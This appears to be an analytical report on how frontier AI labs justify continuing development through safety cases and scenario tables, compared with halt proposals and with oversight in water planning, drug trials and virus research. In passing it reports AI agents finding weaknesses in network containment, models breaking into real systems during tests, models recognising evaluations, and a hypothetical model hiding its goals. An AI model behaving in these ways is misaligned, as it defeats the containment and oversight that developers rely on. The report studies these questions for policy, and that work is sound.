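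In this case, OpenAI had written down an assumption, saw it fail, and stopped training. Training resumed on 1 October after eleven days, according to cash.ch's *Nach Hacks*. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that during security testing, OpenAI set AI agents to attack the remaining connections to the outside world, and they found weaknesses in almost every one. The original gap was therefore not an isolated fault, and OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

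### Safety cases and limits on superintelligence

OpenAI has since made safety cases a larger part of its process. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, the company writes that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings surprises that aviation engineers don't face. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only the reinforcement learning stage of training and recommend blocking thresholds for models that recognise when they are being tested.

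By November, every research job in which a model acts as an agent needed an approved safety case. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes the enforcement system, which can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. The company concedes that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment during training, so it depends heavily on containment.

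A safety case can give a lab a real stop condition, because it rests on stated assumptions that would invalidate it if they proved false. But it applies to one activity at a time. When an assumption fails, engineers repair the safeguard, write a new case and continue the activity. A lab could repeat this for years without asking whether the failures, taken together, mean it shouldn't build the next model.

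Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up that larger question on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Labs would also have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The main measure of whether a lab had reached a threshold would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next piece of text, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower perplexity means better prediction. The test for passing the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

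Altman and Brockman give a new reason for the limits. They write that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. In Anthropic's 2023 argument, the case against building very advanced AI came from the pessimistic scenario. Altman and Brockman's limits would apply in the optimistic scenario too, so even complete success with alignment would not by itself justify unlimited progress.

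They don't say where the first threshold lies or how easy a model must be to monitor, so the proposal includes a stop condition but doesn't specify when it would apply. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reprints, Altman calls it "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. They also don't promise to keep to such limits if other labs refuse. They want shared standards so that careful companies don't fall behind, and they mention the competitive disadvantage of the September pause.

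Their firmest statement is that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Like Amodei's promise to stop, it depends on what the company's leaders believe. Altman had set a stricter standard at the UN Security Council in September. According to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, he said that developers shouldn't train a system unless they can make a strong case that it will remain under human control. Under that rule, a lab that could not make the case would have to stop, even if nobody had shown that the system was dangerous.

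## Outside analyses that use scenarios and reach other conclusions

Anthropic and OpenAI both used scenarios to conclude that they should build frontier models. Outsiders have used the same method to argue that governments should prepare to halt AI development, or that Anthropic's plan leaves too little time to make its models safe. One defender of working at Anthropic accepts much of what these critics believe. They reach different conclusions mainly because they compare building with different alternatives and disagree about a few premises.

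### Four courses for the world

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit in Berkeley that began with technical research on alignment and turned more towards policy from 2023. Two members of its Technical Governance Team, Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four courses the world might take:

- **Off Switch and Halt:** countries build the technical and legal means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere (the Off Switch), and later use them to stop frontier development, possibly for decades.
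- **US National Project:** the US government races to build superintelligence and take control of AI development worldwide.
- **Light-Touch:** private companies carry on with little government intervention.
- **Threat of Sabotage:** great powers hold back one another's AI by threatening to sabotage it.

They rate each course on four risks. "Lock-in" means that the world gets stuck in harmful conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

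| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

In this table, the halt is at least as safe as every alternative on every risk, and safer than each of them on at least two. Critics found it suspicious that building frontier models looked useful in every scenario Anthropic considered, and this result deserves the same suspicion.

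This is partly because the ratings describe a halt that has already succeeded. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a halt would be difficult to implement, would delay the benefits of AI, and is not a complete strategy, because people would still have to work out how to resume. But these drawbacks don't affect the ratings, and the four courses don't include a failed attempt at a halt. Anthropic's 2023 essay had a similar gap, since it described what an alarm would achieve without estimating how likely that was.

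The labs' scenarios mostly concern facts that nobody chooses, such as how hard alignment is. Governments partly choose among MIRI's four courses, so these would be columns in a decision table that lists options in columns and possible facts in rows. The table would have no rows for the difficulty of alignment because Barnett and Scher assume that it is high. They say that it is unclear exactly how hard the problem is, but that solving it may take decades.

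The result depends largely on what is assumed about how much the risk varies with who builds the system. Barnett and Scher argue that it would be about as bad for the United States to build superintelligence first as for China to do so, because the system would probably be misaligned either way. Anthropic's case requires the opposite view, that the risk depends heavily on who builds it. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the race to the top makes sense only if operational excellence and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

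Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful lab in the lead lowers the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 75%, but adds 10 percentage points by speeding everyone up. The total risk is then 85%, so the lab should not build. If its care instead lowered the risk from 80% to 40%, the total would be 50% even with the same acceleration, and building would clearly be better.

### How likely a halt has to be

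Barnett and Scher do not give a probability that countries will agree to a halt. The next table, again with invented risks, shows why that probability matters. People can either work on safety while companies keep building, or campaign for a halt. If the campaign fails, the world is worse off than if they had worked on safety.

| Difficulty of alignment | Risk with safety work | Risk if the halt succeeds | Risk if the campaign fails | Chance of success needed to prefer the campaign |
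|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly easy | 8% | 5% | 12% | More than 57% |
| Hard | 30% | 5% | 45% | More than 38% |
| Very hard | 70% | 5% | 80% | More than 13% |

Someone who thinks alignment is very hard can reasonably support a campaign that will probably fail, while someone who thinks it is fairly easy needs better than even odds of success. The table also leaves out the benefits that a halt would delay. If these are worth more than 3 points of risk, the campaign is the worse choice in the "fairly easy" row even if it is certain to succeed.

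As a more modest first step, Barnett and Scher want governments to build the Off Switch in advance, and they point out that having one does not oblige anyone to use it. Its monitoring could also help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities. They concede that someone could abuse it for authoritarian ends, but think careful design and shared enforcement would reduce that danger. It is less surprising that this proposal looks good in many scenarios, because it lets people learn more before deciding whether to halt.

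An Off Switch could also strengthen Anthropic's own argument. Suppose a lab has a 70% chance of recognising the pessimistic scenario, a 70% chance of saying so if it does, and the world then has a 50% chance of stopping in time. The chance that the alarm works is about 25%, which is below the one third needed to make building the better choice in the earlier worked example. If an Off Switch raised the world's chance of stopping in time to 80%, the alarm would have about a 39% chance of working, and the lab should build. A lab that relies on sounding the alarm therefore has a strong reason to help create the means to respond.

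### A lead of less than a month

*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, by the LessWrong user CA23 (2026), criticises Anthropic more directly, inferring the company's strategy from its behaviour. In this account, Anthropic races to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pauses and uses its lead for alignment research. After that it completes the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, and gambles on a pivotal act. A pivotal act changes the world's situation decisively, for example by preventing anyone else from building dangerous AI. Amodei denies that Anthropic is rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, so he would presumably reject this description.

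CA23 makes a serious case for the strategy before arguing against it. It says that making the world secure is very hard and that few other plans for doing so are fully laid out. It also says that Anthropic's models are less misaligned in ordinary ways than OpenAI's, that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. If the risk of misalignment is negligible, according to CA23, the strategy might even be optimal. Unlike MIRI's comparison, CA23 therefore includes a scenario in which Anthropic is right.

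CA23 also uses a different baseline. It ends with suggestions for what Anthropic and its employees should do instead, so it compares Anthropic with the same company behaving differently. This avoids the difficult question of what the world would be like if Anthropic had never existed.

CA23's main premise about timing is that Anthropic will have little lead to give up, probably less than a month, when it reaches the most capable AI it can control. Amodei's figures are somewhat higher. In the remark that Tech Trenches quotes, he put the lead at several months in early 2026, before the Mythos delay used up much of it. If the current lead were under a month, the six-week training delay he announced in November could put the company behind. But CA23's estimate is for a later stage of the race, so both could be right.

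Whether a month is too short depends on how much alignment work Anthropic could complete in it. If the remaining work would take three years at the present pace, AI would have to make alignment research 36 times faster to finish it within a one-month lead, but only six times faster within a six-month lead. A lab with many automated researchers might manage a 36-fold speed-up, but people would still have to check the results while relying on systems whose alignment was in doubt.

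If the remaining problem would take a week, almost any lead is enough. If it would take thirty years, solving it within a six-month lead would require a 60-fold speed-up. The size of the lead therefore matters most in the intermediate scenario, where a few extra months could be enough to solve it. Outsiders can test CA23's premise fairly easily by comparing when each lab releases models of similar ability. Unreleased models make the comparison less precise, but a consistent lead of six months would count against CA23's argument.

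Nate Soares of MIRI (posting as So8res, 2026) criticises Anthropic in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* without settling how hard alignment is. He isn't confident about whether it is right to build a technology that threatens everyone in order to build it more safely than the competition. But he argues that anyone who does so has an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

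Soares cites a September 2026 interview as an example of falling short. Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject, and came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". If a lab expects to warn the world one day, its chief executive makes that harder by playing down the danger beforehand. Anthropic can answer this kind of criticism through its conduct, and the legislation Amodei outlined eleven days after Soares's post is at least a partial answer.

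### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, where he led a team that studied how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it could be. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains his decision to join Anthropic and help design Claude's character.

Carlsmith's defence of this choice is unusual because he agrees with much of the case against building. He thinks the technology that companies like Anthropic are developing has a "double-digit" chance of destroying humanity's entire future. He believes that no company, Anthropic included, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that the benefits do not currently justify the risk. He supports what he calls capability restraint, which is close to MIRI's position. It would use coordination and enforcement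 to ensure that nobody builds superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely.

Carlsmith tentatively judges that Anthropic does more good than harm. That judgement has to include the company's effect on the AI race, which he does not quantify. The more important question for his own decision is what difference he would make by working there, so his baseline is a world where Anthropic already exists and he does something else.

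This is a sensible way to choose a job, but it can't justify the company. Suppose a lab adds 3 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and each of its 100 safety researchers removes 0.01 points. Each researcher does some good, but together they remove only 1 point, so the lab still adds 2. Each researcher's net effect also changes if their presence helps the lab recruit, raise money or reassure the public. Carlsmith acknowledges some downsides of this kind, including the concentration of safety talent in one company and limits on what employees can say.

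In a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith separates capability restraint from safety progress and risk evaluation. The distinction helps explain how he can work at Anthropic and still want the whole industry restrained. A frontier lab may be a good place to improve safety methods and measure risks even if its commercial success makes restraint harder.

Carlsmith also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should "basically just unilaterally drop out of the race" and turn to advocacy or to alignment research that it makes public. One reader asked what conditions would justify this and quoted Karnofsky's answer to a similar question from the interviewer Rob Wiblin. Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, said he would not use a capability threshold. He would stop if an AI could cause unlimited harm and there were concrete signs that it was trying to. If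 there were a strong enough case that it was not trying to take over, he would see no good reason to pause, however capable it was.

A grey area lies between these, where an AI might be able to take over and might want to, but nobody is sure. Karnofsky's decision in such a case would depend on what a pause could accomplish. The world might take the warning seriously, or it might dismiss it and keep racing. The alarm chance is therefore decisive when the evidence about alignment is ambiguous, which is probably the most common situation. Still, Karnofsky names a combination of findings that would make him stop, while Amodei's promise includes no such combination.

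Carlsmith acknowledges that financial interest is one reason to doubt the judgements of people inside a lab. He planned to accept Anthropic shares, and concedes that staff who hold them could lose a lot of money if the company dropped out of the race. To limit the effect on his own judgement, he intended to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see the shares lose value.

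### What would count against a halt

People who ask a lab what would change its mind should be able to answer the same question. Barnett and Scher partly do so in an appendix of assumptions that would affect their plans if substantially wrong. The most important are that countries can agree on a long halt and enforce it. They also assume that alignment is difficult, that AI will go from roughly human-level to superhuman in less than a decade, and that defences against AI-assisted attacks, especially biological ones, are weak.

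Several of these suggest observations that would count against a halt. If a dangerous system needed only a few hundred ordinary chips, monitoring data centres would not be enough to enforce a halt. If cheap defences could stop engineered pandemics, the spread of powerful models would be less dangerous. But the appendix doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough to abandon the proposal.

Barnett and Scher expected the Light-Touch course not to last, because governments would care too much about AI's military and economic importance. By July 2026, the White House was using emergency powers to delay the most advanced models, according to a news report that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #176 Part 2*. This supports their forecast. In the same report, Sriram Krishnan, a departing White House adviser, says Donald Trump will never support a formal licensing regime. A global halt would require much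 stronger controls than licensing, so his statement makes a halt look less politically feasible, at least under that administration.

Evidence about alignment is harder to use. A supporter of a halt can dismiss a model's good behaviour by arguing that a dangerous model would also pass the tests. The earlier table of behavioural tests is based on this assumption, but with its numbers, a failed test makes the pessimistic scenario less likely. Someone who accepts those numbers therefore cannot treat the break-ins of summer 2026 as evidence that alignment is impossible. If misbehaviour makes the pessimistic scenario more likely, good behaviour must make it at least slightly less likely.

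This follows from the rules of probability. A scenario's possible probabilities after a test, weighted by how likely each result is, must average to its probability before the test. In the earlier example, the pessimistic scenario starts at about 33%. A pass (a 78% chance) moves it to 38% and a fail (a 22% chance) moves it to 15%, and 0.78 × 38% + 0.22 × 15% is about 33%. A critic who expects every result to strengthen the case for a halt makes the same mistake as a lab that treats every surprise as a reason to build. The break-ins could still support a slower pace, because extra time is most useful in the intermediate scenario.

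A halt also needs a condition for ending it. Barnett and Scher would wait for "justified confidence" that development can resume without catastrophic risk. Several employees of frontier labs signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which publicly calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be safe and controllable, as well as strong public support. These conditions are almost as vague as the labs' promises to stop, although outsiders could at least survey scientists and the public. Carlsmith supports the right kind of global prohibition, but he had not signed the statement when readers asked, partly because he wanted to think about how much public support a safe technology should need.

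In Mowshowitz's summary, Scott Alexander thinks one lab stopping alone makes sense only under some combination of assumptions, one of which is that alignment is very unlikely to work, at least in a race. Good evidence that alignment was succeeding despite the race would therefore weaken the case for stopping alone. Alexander also sees a conflict between preparing for a global pause and preparing for its failure. A pause needs public awareness, informed politicians and verification technology, while preparing for failure needs companies whose staff take alignment seriously. If those people leave to raise the alarm and no pause follows, the remaining companies may be less careful.

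Mowshowitz replies partly on moral grounds. He calls building something that might kill everyone "deontologically evil", meaning that it violates a duty. A scenario table that compares expected outcomes cannot refute this position, because the duty doesn't depend on those outcomes. Evidence that the danger is too small for the duty to apply could still matter, but a lab answering the objection also needs a moral argument.

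### Scenario scrutiny

In October 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, described a policy test it calls scenario scrutiny. A policy's supporter writes out in detail how it would fare in one concrete future and checks whether it plausibly makes the world better. A "scenario" here is a single history with dates, people and decisions, whereas a row in a decision table covers many possible histories.

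In an invented example of the alarm in Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, researchers find signs that a new model is hiding its goals. They take six weeks to rule out a fault in their tools, and the company's leaders take three more weeks to decide to go public. Rival labs dispute the finding, and governments need ten weeks to agree on an order to stop. The process takes 19 weeks, or 133 days. If a lab trains a stronger model every 90 days, the next one exists before the order arrives.

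Everyone in this story eventually does the right thing. An analyst estimating the alarm chance might count each step as a success and overlook that together they take too long. Writing out the events also raises practical questions that a three-row table leaves out, such as who has the authority to order a stop and whether the lab can share its evidence without revealing how to build the model.

A long halt faces different problems because AI methods may improve while it lasts. Suppose countries agree to monitor every cluster of at least 100,000 advanced chips, but better methods halve the number of chips needed for a dangerous system each year. After ten years, about 100 chips would be enough. To maintain the halt, countries would have to keep lowering the limit or also restrict research into better methods, which is harder to monitor than a large data centre. Barnett and Scher recognise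 this difficulty, and their list of about 400 research questions includes trends in the computing power that frontier AI requires and ways of controlling AI that don't depend on chips.

*Plan A*, the July 2026 follow-up to *AI 2027*, is a scenario that recommends what people should do. Mowshowitz does not endorse all its recommendations or predictions but thinks people should take it seriously. A plan written as a scenario is easier to criticise than a general call for caution, because readers can object to a particular decision or date.

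Scenario scrutiny is much better for finding weak points than for estimating probabilities. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has only an 11% chance of happening as written. A writer who wants the policy to succeed can also choose a convenient future, so the test is more demanding if the writer also tries futures that are bad for the policy. For a halt, that could be a world where AI advances slowly and stays easy to control, so countries give up years of useful inventions to prevent an unlikely catastrophe. For a frontier lab, it would be a world where its warning is correct and its closest rival releases a stronger model the following week.

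## How other fields let an analysis count against a project

Water planners, drug researchers and the officials who fund work on dangerous viruses have had to decide whether to continue with a project that its supporters believed in. Some set up procedures that could produce an unwelcome answer, and acted on that answer when they got it. A Californian water plan and a trial of heart drugs are the better examples. The US review of experiments that make viruses more dangerous is closer in subject to frontier AI, but it worked less well.

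### A water plan tested in 200 dry futures

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND use a method called robust decision making when nobody can agree on the probabilities. They start with a plan, simulate it in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, and look for the conditions that make it fail. Then they change the plan and simulate it again. By contrast, planners often forecast the most likely future and choose the best plan for it.

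RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes work with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan was to use 75% more groundwater and over six times as much recycled wastewater by 2025. Its managers were confident the plan would work in the climate they were used to, but they had not checked what would happen if the climate changed. Projections from 21 climate models suggested that winter precipitation might rise by about 10%, but was more likely to fall, by up to 20%.

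The analysts varied the climate, groundwater behaviour, urban growth patterns, the cost of imported water and whether the agency finished its projects on time. They counted the plan as a failure in any future where it cost more than $3.75 billion over 35 years, including the cost of shortages. That threshold was about 20% above the cost if every planning assumption held. The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 futures where precipitation declined.

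A statistical search through the failures found that high costs were likely only when precipitation fell a lot, climate change cut imported water a lot, and less water seeped naturally into the local groundwater basin, all together. Knowing these conditions was more useful to the agency than knowing the number of failures, because the managers then knew what to watch.

The analysts chose futures to cover the plausible range, left the wetter ones out of this comparison, and assigned no probabilities, so the result does not mean that the plan had a 60% chance of failing. A manager who thought the three conditions very unlikely to occur together could reasonably have kept the plan as it was.

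The analysts then ran nine plans through the same futures. Some added measures immediately, such as capturing more storm water. Under others, the agency would track its supply reserve, the gap between available water and demand, and add measures only if the reserve's five-year average fell below a set level. Adding this rule to the original plan cut the failures from about 120 to 30. Taking every measure immediately removed almost all of them, though it might have used up staff time and local goodwill, which the model left out.

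The agency kept its plan and used the results to argue for going further. This was fairly easy, since it expected most of the extra measures to be cheaper than imported water. The study is therefore good evidence that the method can find a plan's weaknesses, but weaker evidence that an organisation will act on a finding when doing so is expensive. Water planners found the method useful enough to repeat. According to RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study*, a much larger water supplier used it to test its own long-term plan in a study finished in 2020.

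A frontier lab could run the same kind of search. The table below shows one using the invented figures from the earlier worked example. The three scenarios are equally likely, and a successful alarm removes 30 points of risk in the pessimistic one. Adding another lab raises the risk in that scenario by 20 points if its rivals would otherwise hold back, and by 5 points if they would build anyway. The lab's research lowers the risk in the intermediate scenario by 0, 5 or 10 points. Each cell covers these three possible futures and gives the number in which building is the worse choice.

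| | Alarm chance 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals would hold back | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Rivals would build anyway | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Building fails in 8 of the 24 futures. In six of those eight, rivals would hold back and the alarm chance is 0.3 or lower. When both conditions hold, building fails however much the lab's research helps. A lab that believed these figures should therefore pay close attention to how rivals and governments behave. Different figures would give a different answer, but the lab could publish its figures and let other people rerun the search.

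### A drug trial with a boundary for harm

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die if their hearts produced frequent extra beats. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats very well, so they were widely believed to save lives. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 people in the United States were taking them in 1989 (Maloney, 1989, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*).

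That trial, known as CAST, compared the two drugs and a third, moricizine, with placebos. In *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, DeMets and Friedman explain that the investigators planned to enrol 4,400 patients and hoped to detect a 30% reduction in sudden deaths. The investigators chose a one-sided statistical test, which looks only for benefit, because proving the drugs harmful was not their main aim.

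A board with no ties to the investigators or the manufacturers met in March 1987, three months before the first patient enrolled. It demanded stronger evidence of benefit than the investigators had planned to require, and added a boundary for harm. Such a boundary is a limit on how far the deaths in the two groups may diverge before the board has to consider stopping the trial. Statisticians set it so that chance alone would rarely push the results past it, even though the board looks at the data several times. The members did not expect to need the boundary for harm, and they called it "advisory" because they wanted to keep the final decision.

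In September 1988 the board saw the first results, labelled so that members could not tell the drugs from the placebos. There had been 3 sudden deaths in one group and 19 in the other. The members decided that the numbers were too small to act on and did not ask which group was which. These results had crossed the boundary, but they left out some deaths that had not yet reached the database. The full count, 10 against 22, was worrying but did not cross it.

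In March 1989 the board learned which patients were on the drugs, and it asked for checks of the treatment codes and a search for unreported deaths. The gap in deaths had widened by the time it met in April. According to the CAST investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), against 22 of the 725 on placebos (3.0%). If the drugs had no effect, chance would produce that large an excess of deaths among patients taking them about once in 10,000 trials.

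The board recommended stopping both drugs when only about 15% of the expected sudden deaths had been recorded. The government institute that sponsored the trial learned of the recommendation the same day, and the investigators learned of it the next day. The US drug regulator and the manufacturers then urged doctors not to use the drugs for milder irregular heartbeats. Maloney writes that doctors were angry that patients learned of the danger from newspapers and television, but notes that telling doctors first would have taken months, and more patients might have died in that time.

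The board let the moricizine part of the trial continue because few of the deaths involved that drug and the early results slightly favoured it. The same board stopped that part too in July 1991, after 15 patients had died suddenly in their first two weeks on moricizine, compared with 3 on a placebo.

CAST also shows the danger of judging a project by a convenient substitute for the result that matters. The drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, an effect doctors could measure within days, but the drugs also killed patients. A lab that relies on its models' scores in behavioural tests is also using a substitute, and nobody has yet checked those scores against the behaviour of a model that could cause a catastrophe.

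A boundary doesn't remove the need for judgement. DeMets, Pocock and Julian write in *The agonising negative trend in monitoring of clinical trials* that statistics can help separate a neutral result from a harmful one, but that the decision to stop also depends on the disease, the treatment and other circumstances. According to DeMets and Friedman, the main difficulty in CAST was that doctors might have kept prescribing the drugs if the board had stopped the trial before the evidence was persuasive, but every extra week put patients at risk. Holden Karnofsky similarly worried that an AI lab could pause too early and seem to be crying wolf. The CAST board dealt with its difficulty by spending about six weeks checking the data, and it kept the boundary in place.

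### A funding pause for research on dangerous viruses

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other microbe new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. It can help scientists understand diseases and develop vaccines, but an accident or theft could start a pandemic. In October 2014 the US government paused federal funding for some of these experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a group of outside advisers, for a new policy. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, also commissioned an independent assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific (NSABB, 2016). The assessment cost $1.1 million and was 1,001 pages long (CIDRAP, *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*).

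The pause put the burden of proof on supporters of the research. Scientists could not get federal money for the experiments during the assessment, except for a few studies that officials soon exempted. Labs usually keep training their own frontier models while they assess them.

Gryphon's *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) did reach some definite conclusions. An influenza strain that spread as easily as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of the people it infected would pose a greater risk of a global pandemic than any known natural strain. Every other combination of traits carried less risk than the natural 1918 influenza virus. Making coronaviruses more transmissible would also raise the risk significantly, though at the time researchers had no way to study their transmission in animals. On benefits, the report found that some gain-of-function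 methods were critical for reproducing human coronavirus diseases in animals, but that researchers could use alternatives for other purposes.

These findings were hard to turn into a decision. Gryphon expressed accident risk mostly by comparison with work on natural strains and described the benefits in words, so officials could not subtract one from the other. The risks and benefits also had slightly different baselines. Gryphon compared the benefits with those of all the alternative methods, including computer simulations and chemical studies of parts of viruses, neither of which can infect anyone. Casagrande measured risk against natural strains because many alternatives use them, which is fair for those alternatives. But suppose an experiment carries 10 units of risk, similar work on a natural strain carries 8, and a simulation carries none. The experiment adds 2 units compared with the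 natural strain and 10 compared with the simulation. A reader who sees only the 2 could approve the experiment when a simulation would have been enough.

Critics also doubted Gryphon's numbers. In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, Klotz (2015) mainly objects that Gryphon guessed the rate at which laboratory workers become infected. Gryphon knew of no infections in about 100 influenza labs over 20 years, so it assumed, to produce an estimate, that three had gone unnoticed. Klotz adds that much of the data lacked references and that the public had less than a month to comment.

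Klotz also objected to Gryphon's habit of stating risks as the number of years between pandemics, and used Gryphon's figures to show how a long interval can sound safe despite a high expected death toll. A lab working on a dangerous bird flu strain under strict precautions would have about a 1.8 in 10 million chance of starting a pandemic each year, or one pandemic in 5.6 million years. If the pandemic infected a quarter of the world and killed 5% of those infected, about 90 million people would die, so the lab would cause an average of about 16 deaths a year. Klotz points out that no ethics board would approve a study of human volunteers with that expected toll. The toll depends heavily on the fatality rate, which nobody knows for such strains. At 0.5%, it would be 1.6 deaths a year.

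Gryphon got many of its details from people who worked in the field. This made sense for questions such as how often a lab infects ferrets, which Casagrande notes only the staff know. It was a weaker way to learn how valuable the experiments were, because many of those researchers' careers depended on the answer. But Gryphon also contacted every author who had published an argument for or against the research.

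In 2017 the government adopted guidance for reviewing risky projects individually and lifted the pause. It issued a broader policy in 2024, and in 2025 a presidential order suspended the funding again. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal money for seven kinds of experiment, including any that could make a microbe more transmissible and have serious consequences for society. Borderline projects go to a single review body whose members must confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. A researcher whose experiment may fall under the ban must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A researcher who fails to recognise or report such an experiment can lose federal funding for up to five years.

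NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the policy the first explicit ban on such research. Wain-Hobson, a longstanding critic of the experiments, largely welcomes it in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026). Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that other experts fear the policy will leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak.

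The threshold is still vague. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long wanted stricter oversight but thinks the policy could turn out too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Lipsitch's concern in *Comment on "Gain-of-Function Research and the Relevance to Clinical Practice"* (2016) was a small subset of experiments that might start a deadly pandemic. Yet Huxiu reports that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 are about tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. They remain suspended until the new system is in place.

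Gryphon's assessment probably had little to do with the ban, which came ten years later, after a pandemic and a presidential order. In 2014 nobody had said which findings would end or restore the funding, so both sides could keep their positions after reading the 1,001-page assessment.

### Six tests for a scenario analysis

The three cases suggest questions to ask about an analysis that a lab offers in defence of building frontier models. The same questions apply to an analysis that supports a halt.

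1. It uses one baseline for all scenarios. RAND's analysts ran all nine water plans through the same futures, whereas Gryphon's two baselines could make an experiment look safer than it was.
2. It states how much each scenario counts and how bad each outcome would be. If a lab's staff can't agree on probabilities, they can follow RAND's example and publish the conditions under which building loses.
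3. It counts the project's effect on rivals and on the time available. Klotz quotes Gryphon's finding that a new discovery in virology can spread to as many as 70 new research groups within 10 to 15 years. If 70 groups copied the bird flu experiment, the expected toll would rise from 16 deaths a year to about 1,150.
4. It contains at least one live scenario in which an alternative wins. CAST's investigators had designed a test for benefit, and the board added the possibility of harm.
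5. It names signals and thresholds beforehand. The water agency's signal was its five-year average reserve, and CAST's was the gap in deaths between the two groups.
6. Someone without a stake in the project judges the result, and an action follows. In CAST an independent board made the recommendation, and the sponsor stopped the two drugs within days.

A scenario is live if people could realistically see evidence that would make it decisive. In the earlier example with an alarm chance of 0.5, a lab that starts with equal odds on the pessimistic and intermediate scenarios should stop after an observation with a likelihood ratio above 2. If it starts by giving the pessimistic scenario 1% and the intermediate one 60%, it needs a ratio above 120. Its analysis would still include a row where building loses, but hardly any test result could make that row change the decision. The lab may have good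 reasons for the 1%, but it should publish them because its argument depends on them.

Signals are easiest to set for events that happen often enough to count. Anthropic found that its models broke into real systems in three of 141,006 test runs. Suppose it had said beforehand that it expected this in no more than one in a million runs. If the runs were independent, the probability of three or more cases at that rate would have been about 1 in 2,400, and the company would have had to give up the assumption. The three cases shared a configuration error, so they were not really independent, but a shared fault that nobody had allowed for is also a reason to doubt the original estimate.

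It matters who judges the results, because if crossing a threshold triggers a costly pause, the people measuring it have a reason to miss it. This was part of Karnofsky's case against Anthropic's old rule. CAST's investigators had a similar interest in seeing their trial succeed, so other people read the results. NIH is now extending that principle with a draft policy from November 2026 that would require more independent monitoring for riskier studies, according to Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *NIH proposes one safety-monitoring standard for all its clinical research*. Under any similar standard, a frontier lab that believes its product might kill everyone would need close to the highest level of independent monitoring.

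The gain-of-function review shows that an analyst's independence isn't enough to make an analysis count against a project. Gryphon had no virus laboratory to protect, but its job ended when it delivered the report. CAST's board could also only make recommendations. Unlike in the gain-of-function review, though, its members had agreed in advance what they were looking for, and the sponsor was ready to act on what they found.

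A project can pass all six tests and still go ahead. The water agency kept its plan, and the board's first decision allowed testing of moricizine to continue. A lab could likewise publish an analysis in which building is the worse choice under certain conditions, show that those conditions don't currently hold, and keep building until they do.

### Where the comparisons fail

The biggest difference from these fields is that if a frontier lab stops, a rival may still build the dangerous system. A water agency that delays a project doesn't lose rainfall to a more reckless agency, and the patients in CAST were safer as soon as they stopped taking the drugs. The gain-of-function ban has a weaker form of the problem, since the U.S. Government concedes that stopping all such research, including privately funded work, would need further legislation.

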